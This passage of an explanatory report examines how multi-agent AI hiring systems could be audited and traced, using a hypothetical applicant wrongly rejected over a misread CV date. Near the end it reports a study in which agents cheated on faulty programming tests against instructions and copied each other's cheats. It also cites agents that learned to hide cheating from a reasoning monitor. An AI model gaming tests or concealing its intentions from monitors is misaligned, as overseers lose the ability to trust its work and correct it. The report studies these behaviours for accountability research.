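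Even this auditor couldn't establish whether the software, the staff or the mix of candidates caused the gaps. TalentClue's supplier didn't tell the agency or the auditor how the platform matches and ranks candidates. Nobody had recorded which search terms the staff used or which profiles the searches left out. The data didn't include skills or work experience, so men and women in the same search may have had different qualifications, and 24% of the records lacked the candidate's gender. The audit is still good evidence that the agency should investigate its full-time vacancies.

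Joan's error would have been invisible in these records too. To find it, an auditor would need to compare CVs with the fields the software extracted from them, which is much easier than an end-to-end bias audit. If the software gets dates wrong on one CV in 50, an auditor who ran 200 CVs through it should find about four errors, and would have only a 2% chance of finding none. The auditor wouldn't need to know anyone's race or sex, or see the supplier's code. Being able to choose the inputs and see the outputs would be enough. Cen and Alur call this black-box access, and argue that every auditor should have at least that much.

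### Which auditors need the deployer's help?

Auditors differ in who pays them and in whether they can start work before a deployer admits to using a system.

| Auditor | What the auditor can examine | Must the deployer admit that a system exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the deployer | Whatever the client provides | Yes |
| Regulator or public audit office | Records it has legal power to demand | No, but it must know what to ask for |
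| Researchers with a supplier's data | One supplier's tool at many employers | No, but the supplier must agree |
| Outsiders who send test applications | The replies | No |

A hired auditor can get very good access if the client wants a thorough audit. But the client decides which tools to include, and an employer that doesn't believe it has a covered tool won't hire an auditor. The haulage firm might send the auditor only the ranking if it doesn't have a full list of its agents.

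Regulators can demand records, and lawyers can obtain them during a lawsuit. Chien and colleagues, who examined 15 US legal actions over alleged algorithmic discrimination, add that companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they kept poor records or are withholding some of it.

A regulator can also clear a company that keeps good records. New York State's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after customers complained that it discriminated against women. The bank showed which factors, such as income and missed payments, had led to each disputed decision. The regulator also ran a statistical analysis of the lending policy and found no unlawful discrimination. But the investigation began with complaints that customers could make because they knew what credit they had been offered. The state auditors who rechecked New York City's enforcement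 likewise began with companies that had already published audits.

US mortgage lenders have to report data on their lending, whether or not they use software, and the data are public. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination in 2023 cited research based on these data. A similar duty for employers would let regulators find suspicious patterns without knowing about any agent. Larger US employers already report the make-up of their workforce each year, but those reports don't show whom they rejected. Reports on applicants would also have to cover enough people to be useful, and a firm with a single vacancy for a depot planner wouldn't have enough.

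Researchers with a supplier's data can see whether the same people get rejected everywhere, which neither applicants nor employers can see. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected by chance. This weakens Wang and colleagues' point here that rejected applicants can try other employers. But the software would have recommended every applicant in a simulated sample for at least some jobs.

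The agreement with pymetrics did not allow the company to edit or veto the research. Few suppliers would accept such terms, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other suppliers less willing to share data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring suppliers to give researchers access, as the EU already does for the largest online platforms.

Outsiders can send employers test applications without anyone's permission. They make up applicants who are equally suited to a job but differ in one respect, such as a name that suggests a certain race. The tester therefore knows the applicants are otherwise equal, which the Barcelona audit couldn't establish. In the largest such study of US employers, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 big companies and found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of the jobs. *Counterfactual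 Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies the same logic to recruitment software.

Testers see only whether the employer replies, so they can't tell whether an agent or a recruiter rejected an applicant. They also need many vacancies, because a hundred fake applications for Joan's job would have distorted the competition they were meant to study. Agents may make the method harder to use, because an invented person won't have a convincing public career profile. The haulage firm's claims-checking agent might mark down every test application as a probable fraud, whatever the name on it.

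### A yearly audit of agents that change every month

Local Law 144 forbids employers to use a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old. Yearly audits made some sense for software that rarely changed. If suppliers update each of Joan's five agents monthly, the agents will change 60 times a year, and an auditor who tests them together in January will have tested only one of the resulting combinations.

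Using a full year's records doesn't solve this. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply every month and a tool passes half of each group. In October an update makes it pass only 25 women, and the supplier fixes the fault in November. October's impact ratio is 0.50, but the ratio for the whole year is 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues also found that some 2024 audits seemed to use out-of-date data, from the same period as the 2023 audits of the same tools.

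Results can also change without an update. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, and Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate change that would explain it. Part of the fall occurred because the agency was shortlisting about half as large a share of candidates by the end, which would narrow the gap by itself. But by a rough calculation, the women's impact ratio also rose, from about 0.7 in 2017 to almost 0.9 in 2022, so an auditor's verdict would have depended on the year. Galdón-Clavell concludes that deployers should monitor their systems continuously. Galdón-Clavell founded Eticas.ai, which sells monitoring software, but the figures support the conclusion.

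Combining agents can also change how biased their decisions are. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three AI models discuss a person's details and agree on whether that person had a high income or was a credit risk. They measured bias in several ways, including how much more accurate the answers were for one sex than for the other. In one group, this accuracy gap was 11 to 12 percentage points for each model alone and more than 13 when they worked together. In another, the gap was smaller for the group than for any single model. On most measures, discussion typically reduced bias slightly, but in extreme cases it increased bias as much as tenfold. The models all saw the same facts and debated them, unlike Joan's agents, which each passed a result to the next. The experiment is therefore a reason to test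 a chain of agents as a whole, but its results can't be used to predict how much bias a particular chain will have. Even a test of the whole chain can mislead if it reports only overall figures. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, found that small changes in such figures can hide many changed decisions.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend auditing at least once a quarter, and again whenever a supplier updates its software or the employer changes its cut-off. Full audits that often would be expensive. A cheaper option is to keep a fixed set of test applications, with known dates and matched pairs of applicants, and run it through the whole chain after every update. Such a test can't replace an audit of real applicants. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which uses made-up profiles to test agents for discrimination, warns that a pass is "necessary rather than sufficient".

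But a test set that included part-time jobs would probably have exposed the fault in the CV reader before Joan applied. The firm would have to run the test on a separate copy of its software, or the scheduling agent would book interviews for people who don't exist. Both suppliers would have to provide a copy and tell the firm about each update.

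## Can a decision be traced through a network of agents?

A company can usually trace what its own agent did, but following a decision through agents from several companies is much harder. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They found no documented system in which agents from different organisations pass work to one another, so they analysed a hypothetical one.

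A test set can show that supplier A's CV reader gets dates wrong, but only a trace can show that it got Joan Pereira's date wrong and that she missed out on an interview because of it.

### What changes when agents share a decision

When a single program produces a score, an investigator can start from that score. In the SCHUFA case, the court could treat a score as the decision because lenders nearly always followed it. Joan's rejection has no such starting point, because five agents shared the work. At the haulage firm, one supplier's agent made the mistake and the other supplier's agent determined the outcome.

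Agents can also start other agents. Supplier B's claims checker might start a temporary agent to find Joan's public profile and another to read it, then shut both down. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that each extra agent can malfunction on its own, and that stopping the first agent may not stop the others. They knew of no method for determining when an agent has created another. If a temporary agent had opened the profile of a different Joan Pereira, the claims checker's log might record only that the profile did not match the CV.

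The company that runs an agent can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, but an outside service the agent uses sees only the requests it receives. Supplier B never received Joan's CV, so its logs would show only a correct comparison of two dates, one of which was false.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose Joan's fit alone would have put her in the top 20. If the firm had checked claims only after ranking, the recruiter would have seen her name on the shortlist next to a low authenticity score, and might have opened her CV. Timing can also mislead an investigator. If supplier A fixed the CV reader the day after Joan applied, a test of the reader a week later would find nothing wrong.

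### The records Joan would need

Joan's question would be "Why was I rejected, and by what?" To answer it, someone would need six kinds of record.

| What Joan needs to know | Record that would show it | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents handled her application | An identifier for every agent, including temporary ones, on everything it wrote | Nobody has the full list |
| What each agent received and passed on | Inputs and outputs with times, filed under one application number | A and B each have part |
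| Which software and settings applied that day | The version of each agent and the model behind it, and the cut-off at 20th place | Split between A, B and the firm |
| Who allowed each agent to act | The settings that the IT administrator and HR manager chose, with dates and limits | The firm, if it kept them |
| Whether a person considered her | A list of the applications the recruiter opened | The firm or A |
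| What made the difference | A link from the wrong date to the low score and 58th place | Nobody |

The decision about Joan is easier to trace if A and B file her application under the same number. If they use different numbers, someone has to match their records by name and time, and the two companies' clocks may disagree.

Few organisations seem ready to do this. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. An organisation that fails in one environment may succeed in the rest, so their inference that about three quarters of deployments may lack this kind of accountability goes too far. But finding the responsible person is only one of the six things Joan needs.

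### How gaps add up

Suppose companies fully record each step of a decision 95% of the time, and the gaps are independent. The chance that the record of the whole chain is complete is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Steps in the chain | Complete if each step is recorded 95% of the time | Complete if each step is recorded 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
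| 12 | 54% | 89% |

Joan's case could easily count as twelve steps, because each of the five agents reads something and writes something, and there are two transfers between the suppliers. If the firm recorded each step 95% of the time, it could fully trace about 104 of its 192 automatic rejections. To fully trace 95% of them, it would need to record each step about 99.6% of the time.

Real gaps probably aren't independent. If one server failure erased the records of all twelve steps for the same 5% of applicants, 95% of the chains would still be complete. If no two gaps fell on the same applicant, only 40% would be. If supplier B kept no logs, no chain would be complete, even if supplier A logged every one of its own steps.

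An incomplete chain of records can still be good enough. Joan could manage without a record of who sent the rejection email, but she would need the CV reader's record.

### Identifiers for agents

An aircraft's tail number lets an investigator look up that particular plane's repairs and accidents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one running copy with one user and one history. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as who runs the instance, its past incidents and which instance created it. The ID would link supplier B's temporary profile reader to the claims checker that started it.

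An agent's ID has to be hard to fake. Someone could alter one in transit, invent one in another company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two problems. To prevent the third, the company has to bind the ID to everything the agent produces, much as some news photographs now carry a signed record of their origin.

These techniques exist, but an ID system for agents is still a proposal. Online services already issue access tokens to programs that use them, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a token can't link an agent's activity across services, or link an agent to the one that created it. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments. It leaves for later the case where one company runs a system for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to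 a third. Joan's firm bought its software through such a chain.

An ID could also display certificates, such as one confirming that a person regularly reviews the agent's work. Website privacy seals are a discouraging precedent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that TRUSTe, which sold them, often didn't do the checks it claimed to do, and that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without one.

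### Logs and live monitoring

*Visibility into AI Agents* describes how the company running an agent and the services the agent uses could both keep logs, with more detail where the risk is higher. It presents these logs as options for further study and doesn't call for using them immediately. In one example, a company tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the best candidates. A bias in the agent's choices might take years to notice, or might appear only across many employers, so the logs may have to be kept after the agent stops running.

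Logging is the most developed remedy. Common tools for building agents already record some actions. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents, and found that its records list every call under the agent's account but don't identify the person the agent is acting for. Developers can also make a log hard to alter secretly by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches.

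But suppliers have commercial reasons to keep fewer records. By 2024, some cloud companies were promising business customers that they wouldn't log the inputs and outputs of their language models. Google's promise still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours, but an applicant who got a rejection after two weeks would be too late to request them.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause them, whether or not it stores a record. It works best with clear rules. At Joan's firm, a monitor could have stopped the scheduler from closing 192 applications that nobody had opened. It probably wouldn't have flagged the wrong date, because 2019 is a plausible year for a job to end.

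A monitor can also combine information from several agents. For example, it might detect many agents raising prices together even when each one's behaviour looks normal on its own. This requires access to all the agents, which is easy to arrange on one company's platform but hard across two companies' platforms.

### Tying each action to a person's permission

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action by an agent to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated, and to be open to challenge afterwards. In their example, a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The system turns the request into explicit limits, including a maximum of $1,500. A second agent finds a flight for $847, and a separate check compares the amount, destination and card with the limits before that agent can pay. No agent can pass on more authority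 than it received, and the traveller can later trace the charge back to the original request.

Some of the tools needed for this already exist, such as credentials whose limits each holder can tighten but not loosen. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf in another, handles a single handover well but not a chain of them. Surapani and colleagues tested three set-ups against seven requirements. Amazon's did fairly well at attributing actions to agents and checking each call. One of the others, an invented set-up spanning two organisations, failed all seven. None of the three could limit what an agent learned or did by combining actions that were each allowed.

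Someone must also be able to withdraw permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called VERA, which treats permissions as a network of links and lets someone cancel individual links. A shared agent keeps its access if another valid path still leads to it. If Joan's HR manager cancelled the claims checker's permission but the payroll department had authorised it separately, it could keep working for payroll.

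Records of permission would help Joan less than they would help the traveller. The traveller gave the permission and also bore the consequences, whereas Joan never authorised any of the agents. In her case, the trace would lead to a named person but reveal no violation, because the HR manager was allowed to add supplier B's agents and every agent did what its settings permitted. Surapani and colleagues also concede that a signature can prove that somebody's digital key was used to approve a task, but not that the person intended what the agent did.

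### Signing each claim that an agent passes on

In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes a method that suits Joan's case better. Each time an agent passes on an important claim, it would attach a signed record of the claim, its source, who made the claim and when. There are four types of claim: a measurement, an inference, a comparison with a known case, and a citation. Anyone who holds the source can run a check that returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable".

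If the CV reader had to cite its source, it would send the end date of 2019 with the text it had read, "2019–2023", and a code identifying Joan's file. A simple comparison of the date with that text would expose the mistake before any agent judged her honesty.

The check is only as reliable as the source the agent names. If the claims checker cited supplier A's data fields, which also contain 2019, the date would pass. Inferences are also harder to check, because a language model, unlike a fixed rule, may not give the same answer every time. Sometimes an auditor can only replay the reasoning and see whether the result changes. Kadaboina doesn't claim that the records show whether a decision was right or fair.

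Kadaboina has published working code that passes 84 tests. A separate automated check covered 38,563 possible states of the procedure and found no violation of its rules. These results suggest that the design is consistent, but they don't show that suppliers will adopt it or that it handles the many ways people write dates on a CV.

### Who would hold the records, and could Joan read them?

| Record | Who would hold it | Could Joan read it? |
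|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The company running the agent, and the services and agents it deals with | Only if someone included it in her email or gave it to her later |
| Activity log | Each supplier, and sometimes the firm | Some of her personal data, on request |
| Monitoring alert | Whoever runs the monitor, if it stores anything | Probably not |
| Record of permission | The firm and the platforms it uses | Not without a new right or the firm's agreement |
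| Signed claim | The agent that made the claim, any agent that received it, and auditors | Only if a company gave it to her |

*IDs for AI Systems* lists users, service providers, other AI instances, auditors and regulators as examples of who might see an ID. Joan is none of these, since the firm is the user. Surapani and colleagues say that people whose data an agent handles should be able to contest its actions, but their worked examples are about users.

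This is a missed opportunity with signed claims, because Joan has her own copy of the CV and could check the date more easily than supplier B, which never received the file.

### What the AI Act will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace how they worked. Providers must keep these logs and make them available to authorities. These duties start in December 2027 for systems used in recruitment.

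*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails, and classes it as high-risk. A single product that did all of this would have to log every step. When a firm buys the parts separately, the logging duty may not cover all of them. If supplier A's CV reader is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task, the Act won't require a log of the step where Joan's error began.

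The duty also applies to each system separately. Surapani and colleagues point out that the Act requires traceability but doesn't prescribe a design for it. They argue that existing audit rules are designed for one application and one transaction, while in a chain of agents someone has to join the logs. Two suppliers could both keep excellent logs but have no shared number for Joan's application.

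European standards bodies are drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and another specifically on logging by AI systems. Neither had been published by October 2026. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour changes during use in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a full list of what the agent does to other systems, which data it moves and whom it affects. A provider that did so would at least have a record that its CV reader affects applicants.

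Kadaboina says that rules including the AI Act, New York's Local Law 144 and Colorado's AI law require records that let an outsider re-run each decision. This overstates the requirements. Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly bias audit and notices to candidates, and an employer can comply without keeping a trace of any single decision.

### Standards for agent identity

Work on technical standards has sped up in 2026 but is far from finished. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, shared protocols and research on security and identity (*Before the Tool Call*, 2026). That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed that NIST demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity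 standards to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses (Identiverse, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). By November, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a summary of the responses but was still inviting comments (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and its authors come from companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta. Surapani and colleagues described it in August as a private submission without official backing. A working group had adopted it by September, but it is still a draft.

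Industry has moved faster on payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that turns a user's permission into a signed mandate tied to the contents of the purchase, and the system returns a receipt. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that identifies agents to shops. Banks and shops have an interest in proving who authorised a payment, but an employer has much less interest in giving a rejected applicant a similar record of the decision.

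### Who has to answer for the result?

At least three companies contributed to Joan's rejection: the two suppliers and the haulage firm. A fourth may have contributed too, because suppliers often build agents on another company's AI model. Nannini and colleagues explain that in such cases the AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately and gives their makers different duties.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. The Act relies on providers to disclose information to the companies that use their products, but disclosure doesn't establish who is responsible when each company controls only part of the outcome. They argue that agents also widen the gaps in what each company knows.

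*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests linking each agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, as a number plate links a car to its driver. Several parties could share responsibility, including the employee who uses the agent and the manager who reviews its work. A trusted intermediary could keep their names private and reveal them when someone needs redress, though the paper leaves open how this would work for agents.

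It would be best for Joan if the firm answered her first and settled with its suppliers afterwards, since she has no contract with them. But the firm can't give a full answer without supplier A's records, and A has little reason to volunteer the one comparison that reveals its own mistake. So the firm would need a contractual right to those records before anything went wrong.

### Agents that behave well alone

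Even good records of each agent can mislead an investigator who reads them separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They could fail the test honestly, report it, or cheat by writing code specifically to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

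Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 33% of those in teams with a shared record of their work cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

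Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

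Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These figures may not apply to hiring. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. In the large networks, the cheating stopped when the agents moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 followed the rule.

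But the study is strong evidence against approving agents one at a time. An auditor who tested the most-used model alone would have seen a cheating rate of 7% and missed what happened in a team. If a claims-checking agent could read earlier cases in which the system had accepted a shortcut, such as marking a profile as false without opening it, it might copy the shortcut. Investigators couldn't tell why from a log of the agent's own actions, so the trace would also have to include what it had read.

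Investigators need the record of a rejected cheat, but other agents that read it may copy the cheat. The experiments suggest that it seems safer to keep such records where working agents can't read them, although Vaid hasn't yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread.

### Surveillance, volume and false reasons

A detailed trace of an agent can also reveal a lot about a person. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that if people delegate much of their lives to agents, governments and the companies that run the agents could watch those people more easily. At the haulage firm, the logs would also show how long the recruiter spent on each application.

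The paper proposes limiting what each reader can see. A researcher might get only totals, a regulator might get records without names, and an investigator might have to convince an independent adjudicator before seeing a named person's file. Companies can also store less, such as a code that identifies Joan's CV instead of another copy of it. The code proves which file the agent read, but once the firm deletes the CV, nobody can use the code to find out what date the CV contained. Limits on access do little to prevent misuse by the company that holds the logs, so a firm that handles many applications would also need fixed deletion dates.

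The volume of logs is a more practical objection. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt observes that software agents, unlike human ones, can automatically record their activities in detail, but that they work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring. No reviewer could read all the logs of a busy insurer, but Joan needs only the ones about her application. If both suppliers used the same application number, her trace might fit on a page or two.

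AI can help with longer traces. Joan could give hers to an AI system, ask where the dates first disagree, and check the two entries it identifies. Vaid's experiment with a reviewer shows that AI can be very good at spotting a breach of a clear rule. It is less certain that AI could answer a vague question such as why Joan was rejected. And if a company trains its agents to satisfy the program that reads their logs, the agents may learn to hide misconduct from it. Vaid cites an experiment in which a monitor detected cheating by reading agents' written reasoning. When researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down their intentions.

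Even without such training, an agent's written reasons may be false, as Passi and Singh warned. Vaid's agents often wrote that they copied a cheat because the system had accepted it. But Vaid put more weight on experiments that showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label.

An investigator could test Joan's rejection in the same way, by changing 2019 to 2023 and nothing else, then running the later agents again. Kadaboina notes that commercial language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose supplier B ran the claims check and the ranking 20 times with each date, and Joan made the shortlist 18 times with the right date and never with the wrong one. The wrong date would almost certainly have caused her rejection, whatever reason the ranking agent had written down. To run this test, supplier B would need the other 211 applicants'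 data and the versions of its agents that were running on the day. If it had since replaced those versions, the test would show only how the new ones treat her.
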